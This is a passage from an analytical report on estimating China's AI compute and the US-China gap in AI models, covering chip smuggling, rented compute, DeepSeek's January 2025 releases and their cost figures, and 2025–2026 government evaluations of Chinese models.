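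The same month, Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers with restricted Nvidia chips to a Shanghai company started by Megaspeed's founder. Bloomberg used documents filed with the Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a person who knew about the original sale. Aperia, another Singapore firm, had bought the servers and denies wrongdoing. The discovery is much firmer evidence than the gap in Megaspeed's records, because it places particular machines in China. But it covers only 22 servers and does not show where the 50,000 missing chips went.

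### Compute that China rents abroad

American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so they can use the chips without smuggling them. Megaspeed's largest customer is the Chinese technology company Alibaba. This compute is unreported more than concealed, since the companies that rent it out know who their customers are but no rule requires them to tell the public. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

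He estimated that Chinese companies could use about a million H100 equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would make rental China's largest source of compute and one of the least certain. He doubted that Chinese developers could use it for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But that delay matters little if all the training takes place at one foreign site. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025).

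The table shows how Zakaria reached his total for China, in H100 equivalents.

| Source of compute | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

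The range for the total comes from adding all the low figures and then all the high ones, which assumes that every estimate errs in the same direction. If the four errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be closer to 2.2–4 million.

Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and also reached 2.8 million. He and Zakaria had not shared their results beforehand, but he warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to match. In the 1950s, two separate calculations had likewise pointed to 500 Soviet bombers.

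China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether analysts count the chips its companies own, the chips on its territory or the chips its companies can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, a figure that excludes smuggled chips. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Zakaria's total, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents. Quoting the 5 per cent one month and the 14 per cent the next would make a difference in what is counted look like a surge.

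### The claim of a 6,000-fold hidden reserve

In April 2026 China's industry ministry announced that the country had 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. A South China Morning Post article, published in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compared this with the Chinese machines on the TOP500, which together came to about 0.3 exaflops. It suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of compute.

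The article acknowledged that the two figures were not directly comparable, partly because they measure different kinds of arithmetic. The TOP500 tests machines on the long, precise numbers that scientific simulations need. AI systems can use shorter, less precise numbers, which most AI chips process much faster. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, scores about 1.8 exaflops on the TOP500 test but 16.7 on one with shorter numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*. The South China Morning Post estimated that the ministry's total would shrink to between 120 and 230 exaflops by the TOP500 standard. That adjustment alone cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between about 400 and 750.

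The figures also cover different things. The TOP500 ranks single machines whose owners choose to enter them, while the ministry's figure is a national total. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, had said that China no longer submitted its most advanced machines. In June 2026 China entered one again, and TOP500 announced that LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, had debuted in first place with 2.198 exaflops. This entry made China's listed total about eight times as large, so the 6,000-fold ratio fell to about 750 without any adjustment for the arithmetic. China's AI industry had hardly changed, because LineShine uses general-purpose processors that are poorly suited to AI.

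The same method would show a vast hidden reserve in the United States, but nobody takes that as evidence of a secret American programme. If 72 per cent of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents are there, their combined capacity is about 14,000 exaflops at the precision common in AI training, or about 8,000 times El Capitan's score on the TOP500. Most of those chips belong to companies that never enter the ranking.

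The ministry's total, which had suggested a dark pool, looks much less surprising beside the estimates outsiders had already made by adding up AI chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. If the ministry used that measure, 1,882 exaflops would equal about 1.9 million H100s. Zakaria's estimate for chips inside China, leaving out those rented abroad, was 1.8 million. The close match may be partly luck, because the ministry did not publish what it had counted.

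News reports did not always repeat the warning with the number. VPK.name, a Russian news site, repeated the 6,000-fold figure and explained that the rankings covered different machines, but left out the difference in arithmetic and the lower, adjusted total. Chinese official figures can also mislead readers who compare them with one another. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, which China set in terms of 32-bit arithmetic. Readers who compared that target with the ministry's 1,882 exaflops might think that China had beaten it sixfold. Many Americans made a similar mistake in 1976, when they took the CIA's correction of its rouble prices as a sign that the Soviet army had grown.

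### What satellites show of a data centre

A chip that a rival has bought may not be in use. It may take months to install, it can break down, and it needs a building with enough power and cooling. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so analysts can look for the buildings instead of the chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one such site in Inner Mongolia. In June 2025, satellite images showed coloured smears over some cooling fans on the first building. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade leaves a smear. Epoch AI therefore inferred that the building was running. In March 2026, another building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Other parts of the site lacked the heavy cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch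 AI did not count them.

Epoch AI used the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips could use, and company statements to work out which chips they probably were. It concluded that by August 2026 the site held the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and used 170 megawatts. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

The calculation resembles the one American analysts made in the 1950s, when they estimated Soviet bomber production from a factory's floor space. Cooling is a better guide than floor space, because chips that overheat stop working, but it shows only how many chips a building could hold. Epoch AI expects a future building at the site to have room for 100,000 chips, but counts only 76 per cent of them, the share of racks in use according to local reports. The type of chip matters even more. Nvidia claims that its newest design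 does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the one before, so an observer who knew the power supply but guessed the wrong chip could greatly misjudge the site's computing power.

Counting only confirmed sites will usually underestimate a rival's computing power. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) warned that data on verified Chinese systems should be read as a lower bound, because the data cover few sites and China's infrastructure is opaque.

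### The arithmetic of a training run

A developer's best model depends less on its country's total compute than on how many chips one project can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that the United States and China both divide their chips among many companies and uses, and that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute. If China concentrated its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs divided, it could catch up without making or smuggling any more. Observers who watched only the national totals would miss the change. *Full Stack* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, found instead that China allocated its chips wastefully.

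The number of operations in a training run, *C*, is

*C* = *N* × *R* × *U* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of chips and *R* is the number of operations that each can perform per second. *U* is utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose an analyst knows that a rival trained a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. The analyst thinks the rival used between 10,000 and 50,000 chips at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation.

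| Number of chips | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 50,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The highest figure is more than eight times the lowest. If the run could also have lasted anywhere from 60 to 120 days, the ratio would double to nearly seventeen.

The extremes are unlikely, because the rival would have to be at the top or bottom of every range at once. If the errors in the number of chips and the utilisation are independent, a fairer range for the 90-day run is about fivefold. Learning the number of chips would reduce this to less than twofold, while learning the exact utilisation would hardly narrow it. But if the analyst assumes the worst about each number, the errors are not independent, and the estimate will move towards the eightfold extreme.

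Utilisation is particularly hard to guess for Chinese chips. Somala thinks Huawei's less mature software makes its chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, and RAND reported in June 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. More recent claims are hard to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it claimed.

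Even an exact figure for *C* covers only one training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. An analyst who counts only the final run will underestimate the compute used to build the model.

### Why compute predicts capability only loosely

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. If they halve the amount needed every year, a developer with an eighth of its rival's compute could match any of the rival's models three years after its release, without new chips. If they halve it every six months, the delay is a year and a half. By then the rival will have built something better, so a large gap in compute can appear as a fixed delay between the two developers' models.

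Anthropic argues that better methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to those methods. That is a good reason to expect the side with more chips to stay ahead, but we can't infer from it how far ahead, because a method that took a lot of compute to discover may take little to copy once it is published.

A developer can also benefit from compute that another company paid for by training its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. The owner of the stronger model may notice suspicious patterns in the questions it receives, but outsiders cannot see its records. Distillation probably helps a developer catch up more than overtake, since the quality of the copy depends largely on the stronger model's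 answers.

In May 2026 Anthropic said the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That is a small lead over a country with perhaps a seventh of the world's compute. China might have more chips than analysts think, or it might have concentrated its chips better, found better methods or copied more. A strong model is therefore weak evidence of hidden chips, though some observers treated DeepSeek's models as proof of them when those models drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

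Military and economic use adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Chinese companies often give their models away, so revenue is a poor guide to how widely people use them. Anthropic says that the Chinese military has acquired DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The acquisition shows what the military hopes the models will do, but not whether they would work if an enemy jammed the vehicles' signals.

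## January 2025: how DeepSeek's models were misread

The investors and officials alarmed by DeepSeek in January 2025 were reacting largely to information that had been public for weeks. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) traces the company to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the American export ban, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. SemiAnalysis, the chip-research firm that published the piece, had been telling its readers about DeepSeek for months.

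In late December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that anyone could download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described the model's design, the chips used to train it and the cost of training, and claimed results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models. It also mentioned that DeepSeek had improved V3 using a model from its "R1 series", a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September. A careful reader of the report therefore knew in December that DeepSeek had one too.

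Few Americans expected a Chinese company to be so close. An expert in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The President's Inbox Recap* said the usual assumption was that American AI "was far ahead", and the German broadcaster DW later recalled estimates of up to five years. But OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it believed it was only four to six months ahead, according to The Washington Times (2025). R1 came out about four months after OpenAI announced o1, so by this crude measure the officials had heard a nearly correct figure. The newspaper reports that DeepSeek still caught national security officials off guard.

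### From the release of R1 to the market fall

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, again for anyone to download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with o1 on ten tests, and each did better on five. R1 was slightly ahead on a mathematics competition, with 79.8 per cent to o1's 79.2, but far behind on short factual questions, with 30 per cent to o1's 47. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

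A week later, on Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app was among the most downloaded, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*. American shares lost more than $1 trillion that day, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia alone lost $593 billion, which Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) calls the largest loss of market value in American history. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few. R1 had strengthened the case that DeepSeek's methods worked, but the cost figure behind this fear had been public for a month.

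The fear was premature. Patel and colleagues argued that cheaper models increase the demand for computing, and pointed to rising prices for H100 and H200 chips. By May, Recorded Future was citing a forecast that American companies would invest more than $320 billion in AI that year.

President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". His AI adviser, David Sacks, said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's rules on AI safety. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Biden administration had "sat on its hands", though Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) pointed out that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access to chips. Sacks and Leavitt both took the news as confirmation of what they already thought of Biden, as Jervis would have expected. More practically, the US Navy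 told its members not to use DeepSeek's technology, and CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that kept the app off official devices.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The most widely repeated number was the cost of training V3, about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips worked by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China, with slower connections between chips. The table includes the equivalent figures for R1, but DeepSeek did not publish those figures until September 2025.

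| Model | Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| V3 | Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 | Teaching it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 | Final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3** | **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1 | Training a first version, R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
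| R1 | Training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1** | **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 figures are consistent with one another. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the main training would have taken about 1,300 hours, or 54 days. The company said it took less than two months.

An outsider could also check whether so few chips could have done the work. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a short piece of text). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in 2,664,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly a third of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a well-run project. DeepSeek did much of the work with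 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process faster, so the required speed was an even smaller share of what they could do.

The total was therefore believable, but it covered only the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* said that it excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. A team had spent several months, for example, developing a memory-saving technique for an earlier model, V2, that V3 also relied on. The total also left out salaries, and it counted chips only at an assumed rent for the hours of the run, which omitted most of the cost of owning them. Patel and colleagues compared the figure to the cost of one part presented as the price of the whole product.

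Many people ignored these limits. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeated the claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much.

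Part of that difference was normal progress. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls fourfold each year, and a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the fall could be tenfold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out six months before V3. At those rates, repeating a $30 million project six months later would have cost about $9 million to $15 million. V3 cost about a half to a third as much, which was impressive but little reason to think the economics of AI had collapsed.

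Sceptics made a different mistake. CFR's *DeepSeek*, published four days after the market fell, reported the view that the company might have used more computing power and money than it claimed. DeepSeek had certainly spent more than $5.6 million over its lifetime, but it had never said that figure was its total spending, so the two sides were partly arguing about a claim it had not made.

Observers who see a result but underestimate its cost will overestimate the producer's efficiency. In 1976 the CIA discovered that Soviet weapons had cost more than it thought, and concluded that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had believed. Readers who took $5.6 million as DeepSeek's whole budget credited the company with an efficiency it did not have.

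### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said it had ordered many more H20s. They estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs.

Some people took this to mean 50,000 H100s. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, each counted as 0.15 of an H100, and the other 20,000 are counted as full H100s, the fleet was equal to about 24,500 H100s, or about half as many.

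The estimate is hard to check because it comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells, and the article introduces the main numbers with "we believe" without showing how SemiAnalysis reached them. SemiAnalysis was more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, a much weaker claim than $1.6 billion. The lower figure is plausible, since DeepSeek's parent bought 10,000 chips in 2021 and DeepSeek claimed in job advertisements to have access to tens of thousands. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

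The $1.6 billion, if right, is the price of the whole fleet of chips, not the cost of V3. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training. In a year, 50,000 chips could provide 438 million chip-hours, and V3's final run used less than 1 per cent of that. The lower figure is the rent for that run alone, so both numbers can be accurate.

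Recorded Future thought the missile gap was a better comparison for DeepSeek than Sputnik, partly because American leaders had long lacked good data about Soviet missiles. The comparison fits DeepSeek's chips better than its models, because outsiders could only estimate its hardware, while anyone could download R1 and test it.

DeepSeek did not disclose in its January paper on R1 how much compute it had used. Patel and colleagues inferred that the company was hiding the number because it would have revealed more chips than its public story suggested. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and DeepSeek disclosed that R1 had cost $294,000. It had used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for another 80 hours to train R1. The total is about 5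 per cent of the chip-hours used to train V3. If the disclosure is accurate, the number DeepSeek withheld was small, and Patel and colleagues were wrong to treat its silence as evidence of more chips.

The $294,000 figure also comes from DeepSeek, and reviewers of a scientific paper do not inspect a company's machines. It leaves out preparatory experiments on A100 chips and the cost of V3, the base model for R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. But ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared only the smaller sum with Amodei's forecast that a future model could cost $100 billion, and said the forecast had been "completely shot down". The cost of the last stage of one model is very weak evidence of the total cost of a much larger one.

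### Whether the chips were legal

In 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had built its models at least partly with restricted American chips, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. "Restricted" covers both chips that DeepSeek could have bought legally before the rules changed and chips it could have obtained only by evading the rules.

| Chip | American rules | Evidence that DeepSeek had it |
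|---|---|---|
| A100 | Legal to sell to China in 2021, banned in 2022 | DeepSeek says it used them |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | DeepSeek says it used them |
| H20 | Still legal in January 2025 | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
| H100 | Banned since 2022 | Estimate by Patel and colleagues, suspicions of US officials |

Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the ban took effect, according to The Decoder. In June 2025 an anonymous State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get banned chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, according to OODA Loop. The official gave no public evidence and the claim does not show that DeepSeek received the chips. DeepSeek may well have had some H100s, since hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips probably reached China, but training V3 and R1 as it described would not have required any.

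### Skill, copying and the size of the advance

Some Americans explained R1 without giving DeepSeek much credit. Sacks said DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating, according to The Cipher Brief. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of the Nature paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's training data came from the web and so probably included some text written by other companies' AI.

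One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek was telling the truth, but he gave more weight to the strong results other laboratories got when they tried its method. Their experiments show that DeepSeek did not need to copy, though they do not prove that it never did. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said R1 might have inspired almost all the work that year on training language models by trial and error. People who had assumed that Chinese developers could only follow were wrong.

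Others overestimated R1. Marc Andreessen, an American investor, called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), from a Washington research institute, said in its title that R1 "Reportedly Surpasses" leading American models. R1 had roughly matched o1, but OpenAI had already published much better results for o1's successor, o3. A month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was cheaper to use and scored higher on the few tests Google reported. Patel and colleagues suggested that Google's poor marketing might explain why hardly anyone noticed its model, but also that R1 surprised people because it was Chinese.

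### Did American intelligence miss it?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses DeepSeek to argue that chips and data centres are poor guides to AI progress, since a rival may advance through better algorithms. It quotes a suggestion in The Cipher Brief that American intelligence agencies had not warned of DeepSeek's accomplishments. The Cipher Brief based this on senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations saying they were surprised.

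That is weak evidence about the agencies. The Cipher Brief concedes in the same article that most of their work is classified, so outsiders cannot easily know what they had learned about DeepSeek. It also mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024. The agencies may have missed the company's progress, described it in reports that senior officials did not read, or judged the models correctly without foreseeing a stock market panic. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, so his new team had only a week to read anything before the market fell. Historians can say that the CIA was wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb because they have its September 1949 estimate, but nobody has released a comparable document about DeepSeek.

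The policy researcher Tim Fist told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had caught Washington off guard even though its research was public and people knew it relied on American chips. He said the government's first reaction drew only on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its models could do. Officials could have avoided this by downloading V3 in December and testing it themselves. Better spying would not have helped much, because the models were neither concealed nor particularly opaque.

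### What later tests found

The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release. It compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that one American model of similar ability cost 35 per cent less to use than V3.1.

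CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". The department had an interest in that conclusion. The comparison also included GPT-5, which OpenAI released almost seven months after R1. It is therefore a fair test of where DeepSeek stood in September, but not of whether R1 matched o1 in January.

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, came out in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (1 May 2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The table gives some of CAISI's results, including those for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

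| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

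DeepSeek's scores were real, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated the science test. V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. Two of these tests, the ARC Prize Foundation's abstract puzzles and CAISI's own programming test, PortBench, have questions that are not public. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good reason to trust its comparison more than DeepSeek's.

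CAISI combined the tests into one score for each model, on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 75 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. The overall score gives equal weight to five fields. V4 did badly in two of them, cybersecurity and abstract puzzles, and CAISI measured each of those with a single test. A user who cared mainly about mathematics would find V4 much closer to the American models.

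The Cipher Brief reported that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4, and that Epoch AI estimated the gap at about seven months. These figures compare models that the public can use, and American companies may have stronger ones that they have not released.

V4 also cost less to use than the closest comparable American model on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The September 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models were more expensive no longer held about seven months later.

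Many people came to think more highly of Chinese AI developers' skill in January 2025, and later evidence has supported that view. When CAISI tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, in late 2025, it found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but also a growing number of Chinese developers working at that level. The belief that China had overtaken the United States has not held up, at least for released models.

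Patel and colleagues were right that the cost of V3 was misleading. They also expected Chinese developers to need more time to match each new American reasoning model as the methods matured, and they may have been right about that too. R1 matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, and V4 matched GPT-5 after about eight months. But the R1 comparison relies on DeepSeek's tests and the V4 comparison on CAISI's, so stricter testing may explain part of the longer delay.

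## 2026: unreleased models and the dispute over the American lead

CAISI could check DeepSeek's own scores because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Outsiders cannot do this with an unreleased model, which its developer uses but has not made available to them. Public comparisons of American and Chinese AI leave these models out, so they measure only the gap between released models.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

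In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them without human help. It offered the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post on Anthropic's website, report that the partners found more than 10,000 weaknesses. Anthropic had said in May that the developers of the Firefox web browser, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

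A foreign government could learn from these repairs that Mythos Preview was good at finding bugs, but not how much computing power the model needed or how well it would do at other work. The government also had reason to discount Anthropic's description, since a company gains customers by making its product sound formidable.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The checkable proofs are a fairly credible signal of strength, because a company without a strong model would have needed a great many mathematicians to produce them. But a collection of successes does not show how often the model failed, how much computing power it used or how much people helped it.

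Outsiders know even less about unreleased Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to release their models quickly, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable ones for months. That may be changing, since Anthropic observed in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. Testers can still score a proprietary model if customers can use it over the internet, as they could with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which was not available to download. But they cannot score a model that a company uses only for its own research or builds for the army.

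Delays on either side distort a lag measured from release dates. Suppose an American company finishes a model and releases it *a* months later. A Chinese company then finishes an equally good model and releases it after *c* months. If the two releases are *L* months apart, the Chinese company finished its model

*L* + *a* − *c*

months after the American one. If *L* is 7 and neither company waits, the true lag is seven months. ChinaTalk's author adds two months for the models that American companies hold back, which makes nine. If Chinese companies waited four months longer than American ones, the true lag would be three. And if the wait on each side could be anything from zero to six months, the true lag could be anywhere from one month to 13. Better tests of released models would make *L* more precise, but they would not reduce the uncertainty about *a* and *c*.

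### Estimates of the Chinese lag

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

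By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Chinese developers had therefore failed to match it for eight months counting from the release, or about a year counting from the announcement, assuming that OpenAI did not improve the model much before releasing it.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Qwen3-Max 145.3 points, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2. The top of that range is above the 152.0 it gave GPT-5.2, then one of the best American models. The average lag is more reliable than any one score because leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all scored about 145, and the index is unlikely to have underrated all three by a wide margin.

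Epoch AI reports a shorter lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of these have been an average of four months behind the best closed models. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison between China and the United States, but it would group an American open-weight model with the Chinese models and a closed Chinese model with the American ones.

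The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. Four months and eight months can both describe this gap because progress comes in jumps. If the leader gains eight points with a single release, a rival that was level the day before is now eight points behind but only one day behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing the trailing model with the nearest weaker or stronger model on the frontier will make the lag too long or too short. The alternative is to draw a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

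CAISI used fitted lines of this kind, based on 16 tests of 35 models, to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) concluded that a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out but was still behind that frontier.

Tests of a single skill can give very different impressions of a model's strength. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Two government testing bodies then examined its ability to attack computer systems, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest American models.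 Both results can be right, since a model can be much better at web design than at hacking.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put the lag in cyber skills alone at four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before that, but must have finished the model before announcing it, so the true gap was longer.

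A test by an Israeli security firm in November seemed to put China ahead, but it included no model from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted weaknesses in each run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86 per cent. Each test system contained 14 weaknesses, so DeepSeek's model found 13 and the other two found 12 each.

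### The reports of late 2026

In October Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. The new figure came from the LiveBench test, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and a model from Anthropic scored 83.4. Converting that difference into months would require knowing how fast scores on the test were rising. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made about 14 per cent more errors than Anthropic's, a larger gap than the 3 per cent difference in scores. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese, and DeepSeek's came sixth.

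Mint's headline called the result a threat to American dominance. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, presented it as the smallest gap on record.

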